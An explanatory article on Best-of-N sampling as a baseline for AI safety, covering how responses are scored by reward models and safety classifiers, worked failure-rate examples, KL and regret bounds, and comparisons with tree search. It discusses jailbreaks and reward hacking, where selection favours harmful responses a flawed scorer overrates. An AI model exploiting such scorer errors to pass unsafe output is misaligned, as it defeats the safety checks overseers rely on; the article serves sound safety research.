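# Best-of-N sampling as a baseline for AI safety: why simple resampling is hard to beat

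## What Best-of-N sampling is and why it is used as a baseline

Best-of-N sampling gets better or safer answers from a language model without changing the model. A program sends the same prompt to the model N times, a second model scores the N answers, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. In published experiments, N is typically between 4 and a few hundred. Researchers also call the method best-of-K, reranking or, loosely, rejection sampling. It is different from the attack technique that is also called Best-of-N.

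Best-of-N sampling is an inference-time method, which means it uses extra computation when a model answers rather than during training. Such methods are of interest for safety because users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get harmful answers out of models trained to refuse harmful requests. Inspecting answers before anyone sees them can catch some of what training missed. Some inference-time methods build an answer piece by piece and drop unpromising beginnings. Best-of-N is simpler, and researchers use it as a baseline that a more complicated method has to beat to justify its complexity.

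### The procedure

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt therefore yields different responses on different runs, some better than others, and Best-of-N sampling makes use of that variation.

1. Take a prompt and an unchanged language model, the reference model.
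2. Draw N complete responses, each independent of the others.
3. Give each response, along with the prompt, to a scorer, which returns a number.
4. Return the response with the highest number and discard the rest.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses x for the prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for the response's score. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a reference model and returns the one with the largest r(x, y). With N = 1, this is the same as using the reference model alone. A larger N raises the expected score and moves the output further from what the reference model would ordinarily write, which researchers measure as KL divergence.

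Only the order of the scores matters. A scorer that doubled every number would select exactly the same responses.

### What does the scoring

A scorer is any model that rates responses. The most common kind is a reward model, which developers usually train on human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and choose the better. The developers then assume that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

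P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The model is often a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

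Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would fit the data equally well. For the same reason, raw scores are not comparable across prompts, as Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) point out in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*. This is harmless for Best-of-N, which compares responses to a single prompt, but it matters to anyone who wants to set one pass mark for all prompts.

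A safety classifier judges whether a response breaks a safety policy. Meta's Llama Guard family is a common choice. The operator sets the minimum safety score a response needs to be accepted. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses a minimum of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the minimum can reject more harmful responses, but also more harmless ones.

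A process reward model scores unfinished responses, so it can steer generation step by step. It is harder to train because every step needs a judgement. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), which studied school mathematics problems, first tried an existing set of human step labels and found them largely ineffective for its model. It then switched to an automatic method that has the model finish the problem many times from each step, checks the results against the known answer, and estimates how likely the step is to lead to a correct one. Safety has no such answer key, so another fallible model has to judge the half-written response.

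Every learned scorer only estimates a response's true quality, which is how people or the intended standard would judge it. The scorer's estimate is called the proxy reward. Reward hacking happens when selection picks responses whose proxy reward is high because the scorer is wrong about them. Safety experiments usually measure failure by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that end in a response judged harmful. This measure also relies on some judge.

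### Three ways to use it for safety

The most direct way to adapt Best-of-N sampling for safety is to score N responses for safety and give the user the highest-scoring one, even if all N are unsafe. *Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama Guard 3 1B scoring responses from the larger Llama 3 8B. *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (2025) describes a small model trained to rank safe responses above unsafe ones, using the reference model's internal representations. Earlier, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) drew 16 responses at each turn of a conversation, ranked them with a model trained on human judgements of harmfulness, and showed human testers the two least harmful.

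Another option is to reject the responses a safety classifier flags and choose at random among the rest, which Wachi and colleagues call random feasible selection. It needs no reward model, and if no response passes, the system abstains, for instance by sending a stock refusal. This method is useful in experiments for separating the effect of the filter from the effect of ranking, but not for getting the most helpful answer.

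The version closest to a working product rejects flagged responses and then ranks the survivors with a reward model, again abstaining if there are none. Wachi and colleagues call this constrained Best-of-N. Google had an early system of this type. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a dialogue model that dropped candidates below a safety threshold and ranked the rest by a weighted sum, in which making sense counted three times as much as being specific or being interesting. LaMDA scored its own candidates, so each rating took only a few extra tokens. Ranking gives better answers when the reward model is sound, but it can also favour unsafe responses that the filter missed.

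### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has found a prompt to which 90% of the reference model's responses are unsafe, and suppose the scorer never errs. Picking the safest of N responses then fails only if all N are unsafe. Because the draws are independent, this happens with probability 0.9^N, which is 0.185 at N = 16 and about 0.001 at N = 64. This reduction requires no retraining. If the system can abstain, it refuses when all N responses are unsafe.

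The arithmetic depends on the reference model's coverage, meaning how often it produces safe responses. If 99% of responses were unsafe instead of 90%, there would still be a 53% chance that all 64 draws were unsafe.

Real classifiers make mistakes. Suppose the classifier passes 5% of unsafe responses and 95% of safe ones, and the system chooses at random among those that pass. If 90% of the reference model's responses to this prompt are unsafe, then 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 of all its responses are unsafe and pass, while 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 are safe and pass. A response that passes is therefore unsafe with probability 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%.

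That figure does not depend on N. Each response that passes the filter is a random draw from the same pool, 32% of which is unsafe, so choosing at random among several passing responses gives the same odds as taking the only one. N does affect how often the system has a response to return. A single response fails the filter 86% of the time, so all N fail, and the system abstains, with probability 0.86^N.

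| N | Perfect scorer: all N unsafe | Imperfect classifier: abstains | Imperfect classifier: returns a safe response | Imperfect classifier: returns an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 86.0% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 54.7% | 30.7% | 14.6% |
| 16 | 18.5% | 9.0% | 61.8% | 29.3% |
| 64 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The last column shows that, if abstentions count as safe outcomes, drawing more samples makes this system more dangerous, because it keeps trying until an output passes. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows mathematically that standard Best-of-N has a similar problem, since the chance of a false acceptance on a difficult prompt grows with the number of candidates. The paper proposes a sequence of adaptive thresholds to limit this risk.

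The floor depends on both the classifier and the prompt. Cutting the share of unsafe responses that pass from 5% to 1% would lower the floor from 32% to about 9%. With the original classifier, the floor would be about 0.6% for a prompt that produces 10% unsafe responses and 84% for one that produces 99%. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to performance under attack.

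To give a sense of scale, in Wachi and colleagues' experiment on adversarial prompts, 9.1% of the responses that Llama Guard passed at N = 1 were unsafe according to a second classifier. With one candidate there is nothing to rank, so this figure measures the filter's errors, as judged by the second classifier. The floor is constant only for a single prompt. Averaged over many prompts, it can change with N, because extra samples turn abstentions on hard prompts into answers, and hard prompts have higher floors.

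Ranking by safety score or by reward has no fixed floor of this kind. Both methods select by score, so their error can fall or rise with N, depending on whether the unsafe responses that the scorer misjudges score below or above the safe ones.

### The search methods it competes with

The more elaborate methods mostly fall under tree search: build a response in steps, score several continuations at each step and keep the best.

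Beam search maintains a fixed number of partial responses. In the version that *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* uses, the language model writes N candidate first steps and a process reward model scores them. The search keeps the N/M highest-scoring candidates, and the language model writes M continuations of each, which brings the total back to N. This cycle repeats until the responses are complete. With N = 16 and M = 4, each round keeps four of the sixteen candidates. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes the same scheme.

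Monte Carlo tree search comes from computer Go. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four repeating phases. Selection moves down the tree of partial responses, taking at each fork the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(ln n / m), where Q estimates the reward to come, n counts visits to the fork, m counts how often the search has taken that branch, and c is a constant. This value is higher for branches that have done well or that the search has rarely tried. Expansion adds new continuations at the end of the path, simulation plays one of them out to estimate its reward, and backpropagation uses the result to update the estimates along the path. Language-model researchers sometimes use a simpler related method, lookahead search, which generates a few steps ahead before deciding which partial responses to keep.

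Blockwise decoding sits between Best-of-N and tree search. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, sample K candidate blocks of a fixed length, keep the one that a scorer of partial text rates highest, append it to the response and repeat. If the block were as long as the whole response, this would be ordinary Best-of-N. Shorter blocks allow more frequent correction, but a discarded block is never reconsidered, even if it would have led to a better ending.

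### Why it makes a good baseline

Best-of-N has few practical requirements. Only the scorer needs training, and operators can often use an existing one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that the method doesn't need access to the reference model's weights. It only needs samples, so it works with a model behind a commercial interface. Liu and colleagues add that it works with almost any model, including those that have already had preference training. Operators can adopt a different safety policy by changing the scorer, without changing the model.

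Best-of-N has one main setting, N, which controls how strongly it optimises the score. Beam search needs a branching factor and a definition of a step, and Monte Carlo tree search adds an exploration constant and a simulation depth. A researcher can tune each extra setting well for a favoured method and badly for its rival. Best-of-N leaves less room for this, although the choice of scorer and the randomness of sampling still affect its results.

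N also serves as a measure of compute. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* measures budgets in sampled answers, so Best-of-16 and beam search with 16 beams use the same budget, while lookahead search with k extra steps uses k + 1 times as much. Because the samples are independent, experimenters can also reuse one pool of responses for every smaller N. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses per prompt once and evaluated nine values of N on that pool, averaging over 100 random orderings. Their proofs also rely on independent draws, so they exclude beam search and Monte Carlo tree search.

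When methods are compared by how much compute they use, the most relevant advantage of Best-of-N is that it calls the scorer only once per candidate. Tree search, as Qiu and colleagues stress, calls it repeatedly at every step. For example, suppose a model with 8 billion parameters generates 16 responses of 500 tokens each, and a scorer with 1 billion parameters rates them. A common approximation, which Wei and colleagues adopt, counts two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Generating the responses then takes about 128 trillion operations, and scoring them once takes 16 trillion. Beam search with 16 candidates and ten steps of 50 tokens generates the same amount of text but makes 160 scorer calls instead of 16. If the scorer reprocesses all the text so far on each call, scoring takes 88 trillion operations. Storing intermediate results would reduce that figure but make the software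 more complicated.

Best-of-N performs well despite its simplicity. Beirami and colleagues describe it as popular and cite several studies in which it matched or beat more complex methods. Wei and colleagues, in a survey of tree search, conclude that search helps mainly where answers can be checked reliably, as in mathematics or program code, and typically brings only small gains in open-ended writing. Where the scorer measures the real goal poorly or uses most of the computing budget, they recommend lighter methods such as reranking. Safety is open-ended in their sense, so there is reason to expect Best-of-N and more complex search methods to perform similarly.

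### What it costs

Best-of-N generates N full responses for each answer and discards all but one. Ganguli and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a model against a reward model. RLHF takes more compute during training, while Best-of-N takes more each time the model is used. Their scorer was also the same size as the model, which doubled the number of parameters the system had to run.

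Each additional sample reduces the failure rate by less than the one before. In the perfect-scorer example, the first 16 samples cut the chance of refusal or harm from 100% to 18.5%, so the next 48 could cut it by at most another 18.5 percentage points.

Best-of-N can also make the user wait longer. The N responses can run in parallel, which is an advantage over methods whose steps depend on one another, but the system cannot choose until the slowest has finished. Jacobson and colleagues note that the longest of N responses tends to be longer as N grows. If one response in ten runs to twice the usual length, a batch of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one such response. On a busy server, some of the N may also have to queue, which adds to the wait. The user cannot start reading until the system has chosen. Mudgal and colleagues consider this intolerable for something like an essay,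 whereas blockwise decoding can show each block as soon as it is chosen.

Some of the sampling and waiting in Best-of-N is avoidable. Jacobson and colleagues draw a first batch, look at its best score and how long it took, and draw a second batch only if the expected improvement outweighs the predicted extra samples and time. In simulations, their method reached the same reward as ordinary Best-of-N with a lower combined total of samples and waiting time.

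## What mathematical analysis says about its limits and its optimality

Theorists understand well how far Best-of-N sampling moves a model's output from the reference model. They have also studied how good the selected response can be when the scorer makes mistakes. One analysis finds Best-of-N suboptimal in this setting, and a later one finds it optimal. Both results can be correct because the analyses measure error and success differently, and the choice of measures matters for safety.

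### How far selection moves the output

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of responses differ between two distributions. For Best-of-N, it is the average, over the responses the procedure returns, of the natural logarithm of a response's probability under Best-of-N divided by its probability under the reference model. The result is in nats, and zero means that selection left the distribution unchanged. Researchers prefer to keep it small because a model that stays close to the reference model tends to keep its other abilities.

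For years, papers gave the KL divergence of Best-of-N as

log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula comes from ranking everything the reference model might write by score. A response's rank, u, is the share of the model's responses that it outscores. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, but the best of N draws tends to rank near 1. Selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by N·u^(N−1). At N = 16, the multiplier is 16 for the best response and about 0.0005 for the median one. Averaging the logarithm of the multiplier over selected responses gives the formula.

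Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. The derivation assumes that the N draws are all different, but a language model can produce the same output more than once. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N can at most make the good output certain, which doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing with N.

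The gap is small when every response is improbable, as with long, open-ended answers. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is about 0.0005 nats for N = 16 and δ = one in a million. Short factual answers are more probable, and for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula clearly too high at N of about 20.

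A scorer that only separates safe from unsafe responses creates a similar gap. Suppose 10% of responses are safe and the system breaks ties at random. Even if selection always returns a safe response, each safe response becomes only ten times as likely, so the divergence cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.3 nats, however large N is.

Beirami and colleagues also bounded the win rate, the chance that the selected response outscores a fresh draw from the reference model, with ties counting as half. The win rate is at most N/(N + 1), because the comparison involves N + 1 independent draws, each equally likely to be the best, and Best-of-N selects from N of them.

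| N | KL divergence, upper bound (nats) | Win rate by the scorer's own ranking, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

The compute needed for generation grows in proportion to N, but the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of N adds at most 0.69 nats. Going from 16 samples to 256 takes sixteen times as much compute and adds 2.7 nats. Reaching a divergence of 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples.

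Best-of-N limits how far outputs can shift from the reference model. No response can become more than N times as likely as it was, so a response that the reference model writes once in a million draws will appear at most 16 times in a million answers at N = 16. Large improvements also require many samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true quality follows a normal distribution, even a selector that never errs gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations over the average response. The actual gains are about 1.8 standard deviations at N = 16 and 2.8 at N = 256.

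Best-of-N gets close to the highest possible win rate for its divergence. In small examples that Beirami and colleagues could solve exactly, its curve of win rate against divergence nearly matched the optimal one. They also compared it with "rewind and repeat", which keeps drawing until a response reaches a preset score. For the same average number of draws, rewind and repeat wins more often but moves the output further. If one response in 16 reaches the preset score, it needs 16 draws on average, wins 96.9% of comparisons and moves the output by 2.77 nats, while Best-of-16 wins at most 94.1% and moves the output by at most 1.84 nats. Best-of-N wins more often at the same divergence, since rewind and repeat would win only 92% with a threshold low enough to move the output by 1.84 nats.

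All these win rates take the scorer's ranking at face value. A scorer that preferred harmful responses would produce the same table.

### What happens when the scorer is wrong

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case of a flawed scorer. In its sample-and-evaluate framework, an algorithm is given one prompt and can draw responses from the reference model. It sees each response's score and its probability under the reference model, but it cannot look inside the reference model or the scorer. The paper measures the algorithm's computation by the number of responses it draws. Best-of-N fits this framework, as do more complicated ways of choosing among independent samples.

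The algorithm can use each response's proxy reward but not its true reward, and both lie between 0 and a maximum R. The aim is to do nearly as well as some target policy, an ideal way of responding to the prompt. Regret is the target policy's average true reward minus the algorithm's.

How small regret can be depends on the scorer's mean squared error, ε², and a coverage coefficient, C. The error is the squared gap between proxy and true reward, averaged over the reference model's responses to the prompt. The coefficient is the ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the target's responses. A high C means poor coverage. For example, if 10% of the reference model's responses are good, and the target gives only those responses in the same relative proportions, every ratio is 10 and so C is 10.

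*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that best-of-N depends on the base model's coverage even when the scorer is perfect. If the target's typical responses are k times more likely under the target than under the base model, best-of-N succeeds when N is somewhat larger than k. When coverage is poor, there is always some reward function on which best-of-N fails.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect scorer, any algorithm has regret of at least ¼√(C·ε²) on some problems, however many samples it draws. With ε = 0.01 and C = 16, this lower bound is 0.01. Making C a hundred times larger raises it to 0.1. They use the bound as their benchmark for an optimal method.

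For Best-of-N, they prove an upper bound with two terms:

regret ≲ R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The first term is the risk that no sampled response is good enough, and it falls as N grows. The second term is the risk of choosing a response that the scorer overrates, and it rises with N.

The second term follows from how strongly Best-of-N favours its top candidates. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the KL bound to other measures of divergence. One of its bounds implies that the coverage coefficient of Best-of-N's own output is at most N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. By a standard inequality, the scorer's average error on selected responses can be as much as ε times the square root of this bound. At N = 256 the multiplier is about 11, while the KL divergence is only 4.55 nats, so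 a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the scorer is still reliable on the selected responses.

Take C = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, which is a mean squared error of 0.0001. The formula then gives:

| N | Risk of missing good responses | Risk of trusting a wrong score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1,024 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
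| 8,192 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The total is lowest near N = 440, at about 0.31. The theorem omits constant factors, so these numbers illustrate only the shape of the curve and aren't suitable for choosing N. The total rises faster as N decreases from this minimum than as it increases. A better scorer justifies more sampling, since with ε = 0.001 the minimum moves to about N = 2,670 and falls to 0.08.

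### Why tuning N does not fully solve the problem

For any given N, Huang and colleagues construct problems with good coverage on which the regret of Best-of-N is about √(N·ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the rising term is not an artefact of a loose proof. This regret comes from responses that are rare under the reference model and that the scorer badly overrates.

To see why, suppose the scorer is right about everything except one response in 440, which it overrates by 0.21. Its mean squared error is then 0.21²/440, or 0.0001, the same as in the table. If the overrated responses score highest, Best-of-440 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one and returning it, while a single draw has a 1 in 440 chance. For each N, the most damaging flaw affects about one response in N, because a rarer flaw seldom turns up and a more common one must be smaller to keep the same mean squared error.

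Tuning N to the problem can therefore reduce regret only so far. With the best N, the upper bound on regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), and a matching lower bound shows that Best-of-N cannot do better in general. An optimal method would achieve regret proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, these rates give 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that N must be large to find good responses but small to limit reliance on the scorer.

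An important exception is when the target never favours any response by more than a fixed factor, which Huang and colleagues call uniform coverage. The first term of the bound then shrinks exponentially with N, so far fewer samples are enough. If that factor is 10 and the other numbers stay as in the table, the total is lowest near N = 50, at about 0.08 instead of 0.31. Under uniform coverage, tuned Best-of-N is optimal apart from a logarithmic factor. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) analyses systems that submit several answers and are scored on the best one. It also finds that Best-of-N can match the general lower bound only when N is close to the coverage coefficient, and that larger N can make results worse.

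Uniform coverage holds when responses are either right or wrong and the target chooses among the right ones in the same proportions as the reference model. When quality is a matter of degree, the largest ratio of the target's probability for a response to the reference model's can be exponentially greater than the average ratio.

### A method that limits trust in the scorer

To separate the two jobs of N, Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It has a second setting, β, which controls how cautiously it treats high scores. It works as follows:

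1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find a cutoff λ such that the average of max(0, score − λ) over all N responses equals β.
3. Go through a batch of N responses in turn. Reject any that score below λ, and accept any other with probability (score − λ)/(R − λ).
4. Return the first response accepted. If the whole batch fails, return one extra random draw.

In theory, step 3 uses a fresh batch. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first batch and fell back on ordinary Best-of-N if no response was accepted.

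If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5. The top two scores exceed it by 0.1 and 0.3, which averages 0.1 over the four responses, equal to β. The algorithm accepts the 0.6 response with probability 0.2 and the 0.8 response with probability 0.6, so it is designed to return the top response three times as often as the runner-up. Lowering β to 0.05 raises the cutoff to 0.6, and the algorithm can then accept only the top response, as in Best-of-N.

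InferenceTimePessimism samples from the distribution that best trades off proxy reward against the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL divergence does. Regardless of N, it makes no response more than about R/β times as likely as before, whereas Best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely. Once N is large enough for the chosen β, more samples cannot push InferenceTimePessimism's regret above its guaranteed level.

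That level matches the floor for all algorithms, up to a constant, if β is set correctly. The correct β depends on the coverage coefficient and the scorer's error, which an operator rarely knows. The method also needs somewhat more samples than tuned Best-of-N, about 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε samples to reach the floor.

Huang and colleagues note that if the penalty is on KL divergence instead of chi-squared divergence, the resulting distribution can fail to achieve the optimal guarantee for every choice of β, and simulating it by rejection sampling can take e^(R/β) draws. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 485 million draws, compared with a multiple of 20 for the chi-squared version.

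### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. None of these tests concerned safety. For each prompt, they generated about 20,000 responses, repeatedly drew subsets from that pool, and ranked the responses with four reward models of different sizes.

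With Phi-3-Mini as the reference model on GSM8K and a budget of N = 8,192, accuracy changed as follows, relative to the reference model's own accuracy:

| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (weakest) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (strongest on this test) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The reward model mattered far more than the algorithm. Replacing OASST with ARMO-RM improved Best-of-N by almost 19 points, while changing the algorithm improved results by 6.5 points with OASST and worsened them by 0.7 with ARMO-RM.

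The comparison also favours the new method because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β they found, but fix N at 8,192 for Best-of-N, far beyond the point where a weak scorer starts to make its choices worse. They say that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well.

Results for the other reference models follow the same pattern. Across four reference models, there are 11 comparisons for each reward model. With OASST, InferenceTimePessimism beat Best-of-N in ten and tied in one. With ARMO-RM, Best-of-N did better in seven, even at an untuned N. Many, but not all, of the differences are within the margin of error. With Mistral-7B on GSM8K, Best-of-N raised accuracy by 64% and InferenceTimePessimism by 53% when ARMO-RM was the reward model. With OASST, Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 12% and InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 4%.

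Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences were small because they graded answers as right or wrong, which is the case where their theory predicts that Best-of-N is near-optimal. They expected a larger gap under finer grading, such as judging whole proofs, but a small trial on open-ended questions was too noisy to tell the methods apart.

For one GSM8K prompt examined in detail, ARMO-RM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so picking the top-scoring answer was the right policy. Pessimism protects against a bad scorer, but it can only make the choice worse when the scorer is this reliable.

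An operator who prefers plain Best-of-N still has to choose N. Scores alone are not enough to choose it, because they keep rising after true quality has begun to fall. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* shows how to choose N from past traffic, given one response per prompt and a record of how good it really was. The method draws extra responses to estimate u, the fraction of responses that the logged one outranks, then weights the logged outcome by roughly N·u^(N−1), the multiplier behind the KL formula. The weighted outcomes give an estimate of the results Best-of-N would have had.

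The paper's cautious rule picks the N with the highest lower confidence limit on improvement over the reference model, or N = 1 if no N shows a clear improvement. With enough data, the operator can set the probability that the chosen N does at least as well as the reference model. In tests on GSM8K with a weak scorer, the rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimated value, and both did much better than always using N = 256. The estimates are less precise at large N, because only logged responses near the top of the ranking carry much weight. This is a drawback for safety, where the failures of interest are already rare.

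### The case that Best-of-N is optimal after all

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that the earlier analysis used the wrong measures. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons and evaluate chatbots by how often people prefer one response to another. Nobody observes a true numerical reward, and it is unclear that one exists. Mean squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect which response Best-of-N picks.

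They therefore replace all three of the main quantities:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate against the reference model, by true quality |
| Scorer's error | Mean squared gap between proxy and true reward | How often the scorer and the truth disagree about which of two responses is better |
| Coverage | Average probability ratio between target and reference model | Probability that the target loses if no ratio may exceed a cap M |
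| Tuned Best-of-N | Suboptimal in general, near-optimal under uniform coverage | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with very large N | Can reward-hack | Can reward-hack |

Their coverage measure, the E_M-divergence, measures how much of the target's probability an algorithm must miss if it can make each response at most M times as likely as it is under the base model. If the target picks at random from the best 10% of the base model's responses, a cap of 10 loses nothing and a cap of 5 loses half of the target's probability.

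The regret bound for Best-of-N again has one part that rises with N and one that falls. Ignoring logarithms, the rising part is N times the pairwise error, because selection makes each response at most N times as likely and so multiplies the scorer's errors by at most about N. The falling part is the share of the target that N samples cannot reach. Sriraman and Block prove that every algorithm in the framework has the same trade-off on some problem. At the best N, Best-of-N matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor. It also uses about as few samples as any method could.

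They also prove that the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse by this standard. For any factor, however large, there is a problem on which its regret, even at the best β, is at least that many times their own method's.

One weakness of the chi-squared method is that it reacts to the size of the gaps between scores, although win rate depends only on their order. It can therefore give up wins for no benefit. In the example with four scores, lowering the top score from 0.8 to 0.61 leaves the order unchanged, but the method would then choose the top response 51% of the time instead of 75%.

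Sriraman and Block agree that Best-of-N fails when N is too large, and they offer a simpler remedy. Their variant draws N responses, keeps the top N/M (rounded up), and returns one of these at random. If M = 16, it picks at random from the best 16 responses when N = 256, and it is identical to Best-of-N when N = 16 because it keeps only the best one. Additional samples make the cutoff more accurate without making selection more extreme, so the guarantee does not get worse as N grows. The operator still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary Best-of-N to remain the main method wherever its decline at large N is not a concern.

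### Why the two results do not contradict each other

A scorer can have a small pairwise error but a large squared error, or the reverse. If it reports three times the true reward, it never misorders a pair, but its squared error can be large. If most responses are almost equally good, a little noise in the scores will misorder many pairs but barely affect the squared error. A guarantee that assumes one kind of accuracy therefore may not apply to a scorer that has only the other. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a high average reward.

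The goals differ too. Huang and colleagues prove Best-of-N suboptimal on problems where a small set of rare responses has a true reward very different from the proxy reward. Those responses can change the average reward a lot but hardly change the win rate, which counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally.

The two analyses agree when each response is simply good or bad. Win rate is then a rescaled version of average reward, and both analyses find tuned Best-of-N optimal or close to it. This is consistent with the small differences in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where every task except the small open-ended trial was of this kind.

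### Which assumptions fit safety

The attack success rate counts each response as either harmful or harmless, which is the binary case. Both analyses therefore predict that a more elaborate way of choosing among the same independent samples will gain little over a well-tuned Best-of-N, and this prediction is the theory's most useful contribution to explaining benchmark results.

Real harms, however, differ in severity. Suppose one response in 1,000 is disastrous, and the scorer ranks it above everything else but orders all other responses correctly. The scorer misjudges only about 0.2% of pairs. With N = 16, the win rate falls from 94% to about 93%, a change few evaluations would detect, but the share of disastrous answers rises from 0.1% to 1.6%. If one disaster outweighs a thousand ordinary improvements, Best-of-16 is worse here than the unmodified model.

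Average reward can reflect how severe a failure is, by giving disastrous responses a far lower reward than poor ones. The assumptions of Huang and colleagues, and their warning about large N, are therefore a better fit for systems where most of the risk comes from rare, severe failures. Win rate suits helpfulness and tone, where most differences are of degree.

Neither analysis supplies a usable safety margin. Suppose a classifier gives a verdict of 0 or 1 and misjudges 5% of the reference model's responses. Its mean squared error is 0.05, and the rising term in Huang and colleagues' bound reaches 1, the worst possible regret, at N = 20. For larger N the theorem gives no guarantee, although the system may still work reasonably well. The bounds describe the worst problem consistent with a given error rate, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too pessimistic in practice.

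The scorer's error and the coverage coefficient also vary by prompt. A successful jailbreak makes safe responses rarer, which calls for a larger N, but it may also elicit unusual text that the scorer judges inaccurately, which calls for a smaller N. An operator who sets a single N for all traffic cannot satisfy both. The theorems also do not consider systems that can abstain.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, point out that existing theory, including both analyses above, assumes a good estimate of the reward is already available. They define a property of the set of possible reward functions, called the alignment dimension, and find that an algorithm can instead learn everything from data exactly when this dimension is finite.

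*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) drops the assumption that a single score can represent people's preferences. A group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no response is best. The method draws N responses, has a preference model compare every pair, and computes a mixture of responses that no single candidate beats more than half the time. It then returns a response drawn at random from that mixture.

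They prove upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant, but their measure of coverage includes every possible target, even one that always gives the reference model's least likely response. For long text, this makes the coverage coefficient so large that the guarantee is useless. The method also needs 120 comparisons for 16 responses and 32,640 for 256, while Best-of-N needs one score per response. Still, the method clearly beat the reference model in their experiments and matched a fine-tuned model on a summarisation task.

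### Why the theorems do not settle the comparison with tree search

All these optimality results concern algorithms that choose among complete, independent responses, which excludes tree search. Sriraman and Block's claim that Best-of-N is optimal therefore does not imply that it beats beam search or Monte Carlo tree search. They list adaptive sampling among the open questions.

In theory, how well search works depends on the quality of the intermediate scores. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a worst case in which a response has T steps with L options at each, and the scores give no useful information for the first two-thirds of the steps. Only one opening leads to the best endings, so an algorithm may have to try on the order of L^(2T/3) openings to find it. With two options and 30 steps, that is about a million. Search therefore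 helps only if the scorer can recognise a promising beginning, which may be difficult in safety because a response may show no sign of harm until late.

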